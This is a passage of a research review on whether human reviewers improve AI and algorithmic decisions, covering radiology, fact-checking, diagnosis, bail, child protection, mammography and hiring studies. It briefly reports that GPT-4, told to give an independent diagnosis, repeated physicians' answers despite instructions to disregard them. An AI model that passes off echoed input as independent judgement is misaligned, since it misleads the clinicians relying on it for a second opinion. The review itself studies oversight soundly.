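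The results behind both averages also vary widely. About 93% of the variation in each comes from real differences between experiments rather than chance in who took part. The experiments include gains in speed, accuracy and creative quality, so the averages are a poor guide to what would happen in a particular hospital or benefits office.

The AI agents may also have made mistakes. An agent from another model family rechecked random samples of 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions after full reading, and it found no wrong average, standard deviation or sample size. The researchers checked another 30 papers at each stage themselves. These results are encouraging, but the samples were small. Even if a sample of 30 papers contains no mistakes, up to about 10% of all the papers could still contain them.

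### What happens when a person is added to a system

The 0.53 figure compares people using AI with people working alone, while the −0.35 figure uses a baseline that is sometimes the AI and sometimes the person. Neither directly measures whether adding a reviewer to a given system helps.

Suppose software gets 70% of cases right, an official working alone gets 85%, and the official using the software gets 80%. Synergy is negative because the official does better alone. But if the agency will use the software either way, adding the official raises accuracy by ten percentage points.

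The supplement to the 2024 meta-analysis compares people and AI working together with the AI alone, which is the comparison that matters here. Adding a person had an average effect of g = 0.30, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.62, so it is unclear whether people helped on average. The results differed greatly depending on whether the person or the AI was better alone.

| Better alone | Effects | Together against person alone | Together against AI alone | Together against the better of the two |
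|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 249 | 0.74 | **−0.53** | −0.54 |
| Person | 121 | 0.40 | **2.20** | 0.46 |
| All | 370 | 0.64 | **0.30** | −0.23 |

Adding a person made the results much better when the AI was weaker and worse when it was stronger. In the experiments with a stronger AI, people did much better with its help than alone (g = 0.74), but the AI did better still by itself.

The 2026 paper gives no pooled figure for the comparison with AI alone. In its results, generative AI outperformed people on decision tasks but did about as well as they did on creative tasks. Automated decision systems are therefore more likely to fall in the first row of the table, and more of them will move there as AI improves.

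Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust their own answer. They illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, which used the same interface for several tasks and an AI that was right 73% of the time in each. People detecting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was four points lower than the AI alone. People classifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was 17 points higher than the AI alone.

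Before an organisation introduces a review requirement, it can test its staff and its software separately on the same sample of cases. If the software does much better, the organisation should want strong evidence that staff can recognise its mistakes. The separate scores cannot replace a test of the two together, because the formal conditions for synergy depend on which is right when they disagree.

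### Dividing the work instead of checking it

In the 2026 meta-analysis, experiments in which the person and the AI handled different parts of a task showed more augmentation and synergy. The researchers treat this as a hypothesis to test, because they examined many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of comparisons. Experiments that divide the work may also differ from the others in other respects.

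The 2024 analysis included only four effects of this kind, from three experiments, and their average of 0.22 could easily have arisen by chance. But the experiments do provide examples of how the work can be divided.

| Arrangement | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical therapists comment on the patient features the AI uses, and the AI then makes the assessment | 75% | 87% | 93% |
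| The AI classifies the images it is more likely to get right and leaves the others to a person | 67% | 75% | 84% |
| The AI drafts a summary of a post and a person edits it | 5.8 out of 7 | 4.7 out of 7 | 5.5 out of 7 |

Of the three arrangements, editing is the closest to ordinary review, and it was the only one without synergy. Editing improved the AI's drafts, but people wrote better summaries from scratch. In the two arrangements that achieved synergy, people contributed without overriding the AI, so an override log would not have recorded their contributions. The therapists contributed before the AI produced its assessment, and the people classifying images decided their share of the cases themselves.

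### Experiments that give people no chance to learn

People might work better with an AI once they know where it fails. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reexamined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice or feedback.

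Synergy averaged 0.12 when people received feedback and −0.17 when they did not, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI explained its answers, with synergy of 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. One plausible reason is that people can't tell a sound explanation from a merely convincing one until they have seen which answers were right.

None of the studies assigned feedback at random, and only 24 effects combined it with explanations, so this is weak evidence that feedback causes synergy. It is still a fair reason not to treat the negative averages as a permanent limit on what people can do. But many real reviewers don't learn the right answer either, so the experiments without feedback may describe their situation quite well. Experience without feedback may simply make people agree with the AI more often. In hospital data analysed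 in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026), radiologists at first rejected 30% of the lung blood clots an AI flagged, but only 12% by the second year.

### Why radiologists gained nothing from a better AI

A meta-analysis can show that people fail to get the full benefit of a good AI, but it can't identify the errors in their reasoning. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed to identify those errors. In it, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. They always saw the X-ray, and in some readings they also saw an AI's probability that each condition was present, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI used only the X-ray.

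For each condition, the radiologists gave a probability and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Many of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared the answers with the average judgement of five experienced chest specialists. Some radiologists assessed the same patients with and without the AI, either at least two weeks apart or in two consecutive rounds. This let the researchers see how the AI's prediction changed a radiologist's opinion of the same patient.

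The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When they saw its predictions, their probability estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's, but their accuracy did not improve on average. A measure of agreement with the AI would have risen while the diagnoses got no better.

The clinical history did help, so radiologists can use relevant information that the AI lacks. A statistical formula that combined their unaided judgements with the AI's predictions was also more accurate than the AI. The review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* says that collaboration in radiology is best understood as this potential for people and AI together to perform better than either alone. The radiologists in the experiment had the necessary information but did not combine it well.

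To find the mistake, Agarwal and colleagues modelled how radiologists revise their beliefs. The model works with odds, so a probability of 75% becomes odds of 3 to 1. The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its prediction would be if the condition were present than if it were absent. In simplified form, the model is:

final odds = (own odds)^d × (strength of the AI's evidence)^b

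Someone who combined the two correctly would have d = 1 and b = 1, if the strength of the AI's evidence counts only what it adds to their own information. The best-fitting estimates were d = 0.88 and b = 0.26, so radiologists gave the AI's evidence far too little weight. Suppose a radiologist considers a condition 50% likely, which is odds of 1, and the AI supplies entirely new evidence with a strength of 9. The odds should rise to 9, or a probability of 90%. With the estimated weights, the odds rise only to about 1.8, or a probability of 64%.

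The AI made some readings worse because the radiologists treated its prediction as independent evidence. The AI and the radiologist look at the same X-ray, so the radiologist has already taken into account much of what the prediction reflects. The radiologists therefore counted the shared information twice. Underweighting the prediction can waste good advice, but it can't explain the worse readings, because a radiologist who moves too little in the right direction still ends up closer to the right answer.

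For example, suppose 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a shadow on one patient's X-ray and puts the probability at 60%, while the AI puts it at 30%. Because 30% is well above the usual 10%, it would make someone who had not seen the X-ray more suspicious. But the radiologist already knows about the shadow, and 30% may be low for a patient who has one, so the correct probability might be 45%. A radiologist who treats the prediction as separate evidence would instead raise the estimate, to about 67% with the estimated weights.

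The radiologists' answers fit this explanation. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, they gave higher probabilities with the AI than without it, although using the prediction correctly would have lowered them on average. In 22.5% of readings, treating the AI as independent evidence would move the radiologist's probability in the wrong direction, and the AI made those readings worse. In about 25%, it would move the probability in the right direction without going too far, and the AI helped considerably. In the remaining half, it would move the probability in the right direction but could go too far, and the AI did slight harm. These effects nearly cancelled out.

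This makes the problem harder to fix by training. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would reduce the underweighting, but it would also worsen their errors whenever they counted the same information twice. Warning them about automation bias could make the underweighting worse. They would need to learn which parts of the AI's evidence are new to them, which they cannot tell from a single probability on a screen.

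*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), which studies how people update their beliefs after AI recommendations, also found this underweighting, so it does not seem peculiar to this experiment. It is less clear how far the results apply to newer medical AI, because the software dates from 2019 and gave only probabilities. The reference answer was expert opinion rather than confirmed disease, although the main results held when it was constructed in several other ways.

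### Sending each case to a person or to the AI

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should read each X-ray, accounting for diagnostic mistakes and the cost of a radiologist's time. Most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see the AI's prediction. When the AI was confident that a condition was absent, its advice helped radiologists, but the AI alone did better still. When the AI was uncertain, radiologists did better than the AI, but they did worse when they saw its prediction. If missing a condition is harmful enough, the best policy involves a radiologist in about half of all cases. This supports human involvement in selected cases, but not the common arrangement in which a person sees every recommendation before approving it.

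A fact-checking experiment reached a similar conclusion with a language model. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) recruited people online to judge whether statements were true, with the help of probabilities from GPT-4o. They measured how often people were right after seeing each level of AI confidence. If the AI is 95% sure and its probabilities are accurate, automation gets 95% of such statements right. If people who see that probability get only 90% right, asking them lowers accuracy by five percentage points.

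On statements where the AI was confident, people did worse than the AI would have done alone. The best policy was to automate those statements and send the uncertain ones to people. Showing people the AI's probability for the uncertain statements added almost nothing. In a second round, the researchers tested five policies on participants, and accuracy for each was within 1.6 percentage points of what the researchers had predicted. People underused the AI mainly because they were overconfident in what they had found out themselves, not because they distrusted the AI. Reminding people that the AI is accurate may therefore have little effect.

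In an August 2026 version of the paper, the researchers also calculated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-4o. The best policy would still send some statements to people, but it would be only negligibly more accurate than full automation. However, the participants were laypeople, and professional fact-checkers might add more.

### A chatbot designed for collaboration

Better software might help people use AI advice more effectively. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to diagnose a case, list where it agreed and disagreed with the clinician, and comment on each diagnosis. Seventy US-licensed physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. One group saw the AI's diagnosis first, while the other answered with conventional resources, then saw the AI's response and could revise.

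Physicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when the AI gave a second opinion and 85% when it went first. The AI clearly augmented their performance, whereas access to the ordinary chatbot had made no significant difference in an earlier trial with the same cases. The AI alone scored higher, at 87% in the paper's results and 90% in its abstract, but the gap between it and the assisted physicians was not statistically significant. The trial had only 30 AI answers, so the results are compatible with physicians lowering the AI's score by several points or making no difference.

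The written cases also left out some of a physician's work, because they already included the history, examination and laboratory results that a physician normally has to collect. An AI that does well when someone else has chosen and recorded the relevant facts may do worse with a patient who describes symptoms vaguely. The trial therefore gives little indication of what would happen if a hospital removed the physician.

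When physicians answered before seeing the AI's response, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw it, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. The falls were also smaller. Of the 12 falls, 11 were by one point out of four, whereas 29 of the 52 rises were by at least two points.

The physicians also influenced the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had entered them first, compared with 3% when the AI went first. This happened even though the AI had been instructed to disregard the physician's answers. Asking people to decide first therefore works as intended only if the software withholds their answer from the AI until the AI has produced its own. Otherwise, physicians may mistake partial repetition of their own answers for independent confirmation.

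### Giving people the final say

Some organisations let staff change a system's output mainly so that staff will accept the system. Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova tested whether this works and how it affects accuracy, and summarise the results in Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*. In autumn 2021, 292 students at ETH Zurich used short personal profiles to predict how well other people had done in a mathematics test. They could get an estimate from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers selected human estimates that were almost identical to the model's, and told participants that the two sources were equally accurate on average.

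Participants chose the model 66% of the time when they had to accept its estimate unchanged. That share rose by seven percentage points when they could adjust the estimate, but their adjustments made the final predictions less accurate. They were also less likely to adjust estimates with large errors, and tended to make smaller changes when they did. Even a monitor with a high override rate is of little use in an emergency if they mostly correct small errors.

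In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, participants adjusted the model's estimates less often than the nearly identical human ones. Predictions based on the model's estimates were slightly less accurate than those based on the human ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the chest X-ray experiment by Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, the label on wrong advice had no significant effect on physicians' accuracy. The lower adjustment rate in Sele and Chugunova's experiment is compatible with that result, because a label can change how often people intervene without changing how well they do it.

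Higher uptake could still justify giving people the final say, if they would otherwise rely on something worse. It could not improve accuracy in this experiment, because the alternative to the model was an equally good human estimate. In an office, the alternative may be an official's unaided judgement. Suppose the right to adjust raises use of the model from 66% to 73% of cases, as it did here, and that adjustments cost L points of accuracy whenever people use the model. If the model is G points more accurate than unaided judgement, the right to adjust improves overall accuracy only if:

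0.07 × G > 0.73 × L

The model's advantage must therefore be more than about ten times the accuracy lost through adjustments. If adjustments lower accuracy by one point, the model would have to be at least 10.4 points better than the officials. The condition is easier to meet where staff would otherwise refuse to use the system, because uptake could then rise by much more than seven points.

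## Randomised trials in courts, child protection and cancer screening

Laboratory experiments use prepared cases, so a participant who follows bad advice doesn't send anyone to jail or leave a cancer undetected. In a field trial, researchers randomly choose which real cases get the software or the human check, then track what happens to the people affected. Random assignment keeps difficult cases from collecting in one group, as they do in ordinary work. Field trials also include conditions that laboratory experiments tend to leave out, such as a full workload and staff who ignore the tool.

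Field trials usually lack a group of cases that the software decides alone, often because the law requires a person to decide. Most therefore measure augmentation but do not test whether people improve on the software alone. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, distinguishes how software compares with judges from how its advice affects them. It points out that a tool can predict better than judges without its advice improving their decisions.

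### A risk score for a judge in Wisconsin

At a defendant's first appearance in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge either releases the person without payment or demands cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history to score the risk that a released defendant will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation of release or bail. For two and a half years, the court received the assessment for a randomly chosen half of eligible defendants. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe this as the first real-world randomised trial of how algorithmic risk scores affect judges' decisions. The trial could not continue after January 2020, when the county began providing the assessment for every eligible defendant in custody. Clark-Bernhardt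 (2019) announced the change in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*.

The main analysis is *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, which the journal PNAS published in 2025. It covers 1,891 first-arrest cases. The longer version that Ben-Michael and colleagues (2024) released earlier gives these counts:

| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw the recommendation |
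|---|---|---|
| Release, as recommended | 510 | 543 |
| Bail, as recommended | 149 | 173 |
| Release, against a recommendation of bail | 195 | 162 |
| Bail, against a recommendation of release | 89 | 70 |
| **Agreement rate** | **69.9%** | **75.5%** |

The judge's decisions matched the formula's recommendation almost 70% of the time even when the judge had not seen it. Showing it raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, so the judge would have made most of the matching decisions anyway. An auditor needs the control group to see this. With only the right-hand column, the auditor might conclude that the judge followed the formula three-quarters of the time.

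Seeing the recommendation did not measurably reduce the judge's errors. The judge also used bail about as often overall with the recommendation (25.6% of cases) as without it (25.2%), because it made the judge somewhat harsher where it favoured bail and somewhat more lenient where it favoured release.

Ben-Michael and colleagues count bad releases, after which the person reoffends, and needless bail for people who would not have reoffended if released. They measure reoffending mainly by new arrests. Nobody can observe needless bail directly, but random assignment lets the researchers estimate how much the recommendation changes the number of cases without knowing the number in either group. This works because both groups should contain about the same share of people who would not reoffend if released. Suppose that share is 75 of every 100 defendants. If the judge releases 60 of those 75 without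 the recommendation and 62 with it, needless bail falls from 15 people to 13. If the true number were 80 instead of 75, needless bail would fall from 20 people to 18, and the difference would still be two.

### Comparing the judge with the formula alone

The formula never set bail by itself, but it produced a recommendation for every defendant, so the researchers could work out what it would have decided. Where the judge agreed with it, both would have made the same errors, so only the disagreements matter for comparing them. The left-hand column of the table contains 284 disagreements.

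In 195 of these cases, the judge released someone for whom the formula recommended bail. These people were free, so records show whether they reoffended. If a third of them did, following the formula would have prevented 65 bad releases but imposed needless bail on the other 130 people.

In the remaining 89 cases the judge imposed bail on someone the formula would have released, and nobody knows how these people would have behaved. The researchers therefore calculate the best and worst outcomes for the formula. At best, none of the 89 would have reoffended, and the formula would have spared them all needless bail but still imposed 41 more needless bail orders than the judge (130 minus 89). At worst, all 89 would have reoffended, and it would have imposed 130 more. The formula therefore produces more needless bail than the judge however many of the 89 would have reoffended.

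The total number of errors is less certain. With the same invented figures, the formula would make 24 fewer errors than the judge at best and 154 more at worst. Whether the formula or the judge does better also depends on how harmful each type of error is. If needless bail is more than about 1.6 times as harmful as a bad release, the judge does better even in the formula's best case.

The second group narrows the range further. Of the people the formula would have released, the judge released 85% without the recommendation and 89% with it. Because the groups were formed at random, the extra outcomes observed in one group also limit what could be true in the other.

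The real results resemble the example. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the formula alone would have imposed substantially more needless bail than the judge, with no clear difference in bad releases. The judge did clearly better if needless bail is at least 1.78 times as harmful as a bad release. Below that ratio, the result is ambiguous, and no ratio between 0.01 and 100 clearly favoured the formula. The 2024 version reports a similar threshold of 1.63 when the outcome is a missed court date, but only 0.35 for violent crime. Among non-white defendants, the formula made significantly more errors even when both kinds of error were weighted equally.

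This is good evidence that the judge protected defendants from needless bail, but not that the judge predicted crime better than the formula. The formula recommended bail for 36% of defendants, while the judge imposed it on about 25%. Using the same scores with a higher cut-off would result in bail less often, and might compare better with the judge's decisions. In the terms of signal detection theory, the formula may have had the wrong response bias (where it set the cut-off) rather than low sensitivity (how well it distinguished high-risk from low-risk defendants).

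The method can test such alternatives on the existing records without a new trial. The researchers tried it with Llama 3, an older language model. Given the same recorded facts about each defendant, Llama 3 also imposed more needless bail than the judge. The researchers also examined when a judge should see the recommendation, and found that it helped only when several risk factors were high. Showing it only in those cases would reduce the error rate by about one percentage point compared with never showing it.

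The results come from about 40% of the cases enrolled in the trial, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of their method. Grimon and Mills, who ran the child protection trial described next, note that the original study evaluated a single judge. The method also counts bail as correct for anyone who would have reoffended after release, even if bail would not have stopped them. But the effect of advice seems to be small outside Dane County too. Across the studies that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed, such tools changed judges' bail and sentencing decisions only slightly, if at all.

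### A risk score for child protection teams

A similar score had better results in a large Colorado county. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, studied teams of about five social workers who decide each weekday morning which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate, and choose about 30% of them. For a randomly chosen half of households, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 for each child. The score predicted the chance that the authorities would place the child in foster care within two years, based mainly on the family's past contact with child protection. The software did not have access to the new allegation, which the workers had just heard.

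The trial included 4,681 children and ran for 17 months. Consulting the score was voluntary, but teams wrote it down in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it. Grimon and Mills used statewide hospital records to look for signs of maltreatment, such as injuries, urgent admissions and exposure to drugs. They combined six measures into an index of harm.

Harm was 0.05 standard deviations lower among children whose teams had access to the score (p = 0.046). Admissions involving injury fell by 21%, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children, although this result was not significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.068). The share of children with extremely high harm fell from 1.5% to 0.6%. When a technical problem prevented teams from seeing scores they should have had, the children's outcomes resembled those of the control group, which supports the view that the score reduced harm.

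The evidence is promising but not overwhelming. The researchers chose the six measures in advance, but not the method of combining them. All six moved in the right direction, but none fell significantly by itself at the 5% level. A simpler count of relevant hospital visits fell by 13% (p = 0.10).

The usual engagement rates would not have shown an improvement. Teams with the score did not investigate more families, investigate high-scoring children more often or spend significantly longer on discussions. An auditor who measured agreement between scores and investigations would have found almost no relationship in either group, and might have concluded that workers were ignoring the tool.

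Access to the score changed which children the teams chose to investigate. Investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited when the team had the score, compared with 6% in the control group. Investigators did not normally see the scores, so it is less likely that they found more injuries only because they searched harder. Among children whom teams decided not to investigate, those whose team had the score also suffered less harm afterwards. Nobody intervened for these children in either group, so the difference indicates that teams with the score were better at recognising who was safe.

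Notes from the discussions suggest how this happened. With access to the score, workers mentioned siblings or custody 7% more often in relative terms, and words such as "new", "prior" or "immediate" 6.5% more often. Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers the effort of piecing together the family's history, so they could concentrate on what the new report added. The benefits occurred almost entirely in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. Their explanation fits the data, but the trial did not test it separately, and seeing any number at all might have reminded workers to consider the family's history.

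### Could the child protection score have worked alone?

The county could not base the decision to investigate on the score alone, because state law requires an investigation of some allegations whatever the family's history. The law also prohibits investigating a family with a long history if the new report does not describe abuse or neglect. Grimon and Mills instead estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores.

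The researchers knew the outcomes for control-group children where the workers' decisions matched this rule. For children whom workers had investigated but the rule would have skipped, they assumed that skipping the investigation would have done no harm, which favours the software. For children whom only the rule would have investigated, they tried a range of possible benefits from an investigation. Under realistic assumptions about those benefits, workers with the score did slightly better than the software, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

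The trial gives decent evidence that the score helped workers, and weaker evidence that the workers improved on the score. The second finding is more encouraging than it may look, because the comparison resolved uncertainties in the software's favour. The estimate is also of little use for judging software designed specifically to decide whether to investigate. The score predicts which children are at risk, but an investigation may do little for a high-risk child whose family already has a caseworker.

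Grimon and Mills also examined a milder form of automation, in which every child above a certain score is investigated. Among children with the top score of 20 whom workers did not investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above the mean in the control group, where workers could not see the score, but only about 0.1 when workers could see it. A mandatory rule might have helped workers who lacked the score, but it would have added little for those who had it.

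The effects on different groups complicate any choice between people and software. Without the scores, workers investigated Black children much more often than other children with similarly low scores. This gap largely disappeared when workers could see the scores, although the trial included only 170 Black children. If decisions had followed the software alone, Hispanic and low-income children would have been investigated significantly more often than they were by workers without it, a disparity that human review seems to have reduced.

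Fitzpatrick and colleagues ran a similar trial elsewhere and found slightly shorter discussions and some change in investigation rates. Grimon and Mills explain that the trial was too small to detect effects on children because of disruption from COVID and a different method of random assignment. Fitzpatrick and colleagues assigned the tool by team and day, so a family reported twice could move from one group to the other.

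### One radiologist instead of two

Both trials added software to a human decision. The Swedish MASAI trial also removed some of the human involvement, so it comes closer to testing how much review is necessary. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Swedish screening. In MASAI, AI software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that one radiologist read scans with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The control group had two radiologists and no AI.

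Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers and reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%. If the standard is two readings per scan, radiologists did an average of about 1.1 readings per scan with AI. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives the detection rates as 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, an earlier safety analysis of the first 80,033 women found a smaller increase in detection that narrowly missed statistical significance.

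Screening can find more cancers without getting better, because some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have caused trouble. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for about 106,000 women.

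| | AI with one or two radiologists | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity here is the share of all these cancers that screening found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom radiologists cleared. The AI group had 82 interval cancers and the control group had 93, which Lund University presents as 12% fewer. The trial can't establish a reduction, because the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 35% fewer to 18% more. It was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it narrowly did so.

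The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation, because most of the additional cancers would probably not have appeared within two years anyway. Screening found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2. Finding the additional cancers early may still save lives, and *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* considers this more likely than needless diagnosis, because most were small, invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Gommers and colleagues also counted fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive types, 43 compared with 59. But two years of follow-up is too short to show whether fewer women die.

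In the MASAI trial, human readings per scan fell by almost half, yet screening found more cancers with no rise in false alarms. This result is awkward for an organisation that reports how much people did. A policy requiring two human readers for every scan would have ruled out the arrangement with the better detection rate.

The trial introduced AI and reduced human reading at the same time, so it does not show that removing a reader caused the improvement. AI with two readers for every scan might have found still more cancers. At least one radiologist read every scan, so the trial also does not show that the remaining radiologist is unnecessary. Seeing the AI's marks may have caused some automation bias among radiologists, but not enough to cancel the overall gain.

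### Other screening trials

In January 2026, AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* described MASAI as the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening with published results. Studies without random assignment have had similar results, with increases of 17% and 18% in cancers found. These studies are weaker evidence because the women or clinics that got AI may have differed from those that did not.

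One such study, ScreenTrustCAD, kept both radiologists and added the AI as a third reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the radiologists did not see the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the scan went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This arrangement did better than conventional reading. It also avoids one cause of automation bias, because the radiologists finish their own assessments first.

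*AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustMRI, a randomised trial that uses AI to check negative mammograms. The trial invited women who had a normal mammogram but an AI score in the top 6.9%, then randomly chose which of those who agreed would receive an additional MRI scan. Its main outcome is advanced breast cancer within 27 months. Because only high-scoring women could take part, the trial can show whether MRI helps them, but not whether the AI selects women better than another method would.

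### Why the results differ

| | Bail in Wisconsin | Child protection in Colorado | Mammography in Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | One judge | A team of about five | One or two radiologists |
| What they saw from the software | A recommendation and risk scores | A risk score | A risk score and marks on the image |
| Accuracy of the software (AUC) | 0.64 to 0.73 for tools of this type | 0.76 | About 0.93 for a later version |
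| Effect of the new arrangement | No clear change in errors | Less harm to children | More cancers found with less reading |
| Evidence on the software alone | More needless bail | No clear difference | None |

AUC is the chance that the software gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case with the bad outcome than to one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The figures are only roughly comparable because the three tools predict different things. Software accuracy probably doesn't explain why the child protection teams benefited and the judge did not, because their tools had similar AUCs. It may help explain why Swedish hospitals could safely drop a reader from most scans.

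The gap between the first two trials may also be smaller than it looks, because a result just below the usual significance threshold in one and no detectable effect in the other are compatible with modest benefits in both. If the difference is real, the form of the advice is a plausible cause. The judge received a recommendation on the decision itself and could accept or reject it, whereas the child protection teams received a summary of the past and still had to work out what the new allegation meant. Team discussion may have helped too, although Grimon and Mills did not detect a clear difference in harm between larger and smaller teams.

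In both settings, people had information that the software lacked and could use it to improve on the software's output. In MASAI, by contrast, radiologists and the AI worked from the same images, so a second human reader had less to add on scans that the software scored as low-risk. The trial used the AI to decide which scans should get a second reader, much as Agarwal and colleagues had recommended for chest X-rays. Finding out whether the lowest-risk scans need even a first reader would take another trial, in which some of those scans went to no radiologist.

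## Institutional records: do more overrides go with better outcomes?

Few organisations run randomised trials, but courts, employers and retailers have years of records showing when people overrode a system and what happened next. These records are the most direct evidence on whether more overriding goes with better outcomes, but they are easy to misread because people often override in unusual cases and some outcomes stay unknown. The most useful studies compare people who faced similar cases but decided differently, or check the same case with and without the override.

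### Hiring managers and a job test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green (best), yellow or red (worst). Managers saw the ratings but could hire anyone. The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone and passed over an applicant with a better rating, and they judged hires mainly by how long they stayed in the job.

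According to NBER's *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, a hiring test increased average tenure by about 15%, even though managers kept the final decision. But managers who made more exceptions to the test's recommendations hired people who left sooner. Hoffman and colleagues compared managers with similar applicant pools, because a manager with hardly any applicants rated green by the test would probably have hired people who left early anyway.

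If managers had mostly made exceptions because they knew something the test missed, those who made more exceptions should have had better hires. Managers might instead have accepted shorter tenure to get workers who were better in other ways, but Hoffman and colleagues consider this unlikely to explain the result. Because the result is an average, some managers may still have made good exceptions. Identifying people who do requires many decisions by the same person, which courts can supply.

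### Bail judges and a risk score

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, analysed 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided between 2016 and 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic US city. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court and of committing a new crime. It recommended detention for the roughly 16% of defendants with the highest new-crime scores and release for everyone else. The judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of those to release, or 18% of all recommendations. Defendants who could not pay the bail a judge had set counted as detained, so some overrides depended partly on how much money the defendant had.

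A strict judge will see less misconduct than a lenient one because fewer defendants are free to miss court or reoffend. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the court had instead released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. Unlike the comparison in the Wisconsin bail trial, this one does not depend on where the algorithm's designers set the cut-off. It measures only how well the judge and the algorithm distinguish risky defendants from safe ones.

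Judges had detained some of the people the algorithm would have released, so Angelova and colleagues had to estimate how many of them would have committed misconduct if released. They used the fact that the court assigns cases to judges almost at random within each shift, so all judges see similar defendants. The most lenient judges release nearly everyone below a given score. Suppose that judges who release 80% of a low-scoring group see misconduct by 12% of those released, and judges who release 90% see 13%. Extending that trend to a release rate of 100% gives 14% for the whole group, which is the algorithm's misconduct rate at that cut-off. A judge who released the same number of people but had a misconduct rate of 17% did three percentage points worse than the algorithm.

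On average, misconduct among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm, an increase of about 15%. Around 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and an estimated 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random.

The rate of misconduct (missing court or being arrested again) was 15.9% among the defendants whom judges released, and Angelova and colleagues estimate that it would have been 14.7% if judges had released everyone. Since judges released 83% of defendants, these figures imply that the rate among the detained defendants would have been only about 9%. That number is rough, because a small error in the 14.7% changes it a lot, but it suggests that the detained defendants were, on average, no riskier than the released ones. Money bail may be one reason, since it keeps people in jail for being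 poor, whatever their risk.

These results depend on the near-random assignment of cases. Without it, the same records would be compatible with anything from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm. Given near-random assignment, the finding is fairly robust, since a more cautious extrapolation still put at least 87% of judges below the algorithm, and weighting each type of misconduct by its cost to society gave 91%.

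### What the better judges did differently

About 10% of the judges did better than the algorithm, but Angelova and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship between how often a judge overrode the algorithm and how well that judge performed. Override rates therefore would not have identified the better judges. A sample of 62 judges is too small to rule out a modest relationship. But the better and weaker judges also overrode in similar parts of the risk range and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so their override logs would have looked much alike.

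Experience, gender, race, political affiliation and a law degree did not significantly predict performance either. Only a background in law enforcement did. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, which includes every judge with more than a 10% chance of having beaten the algorithm, a generous threshold.

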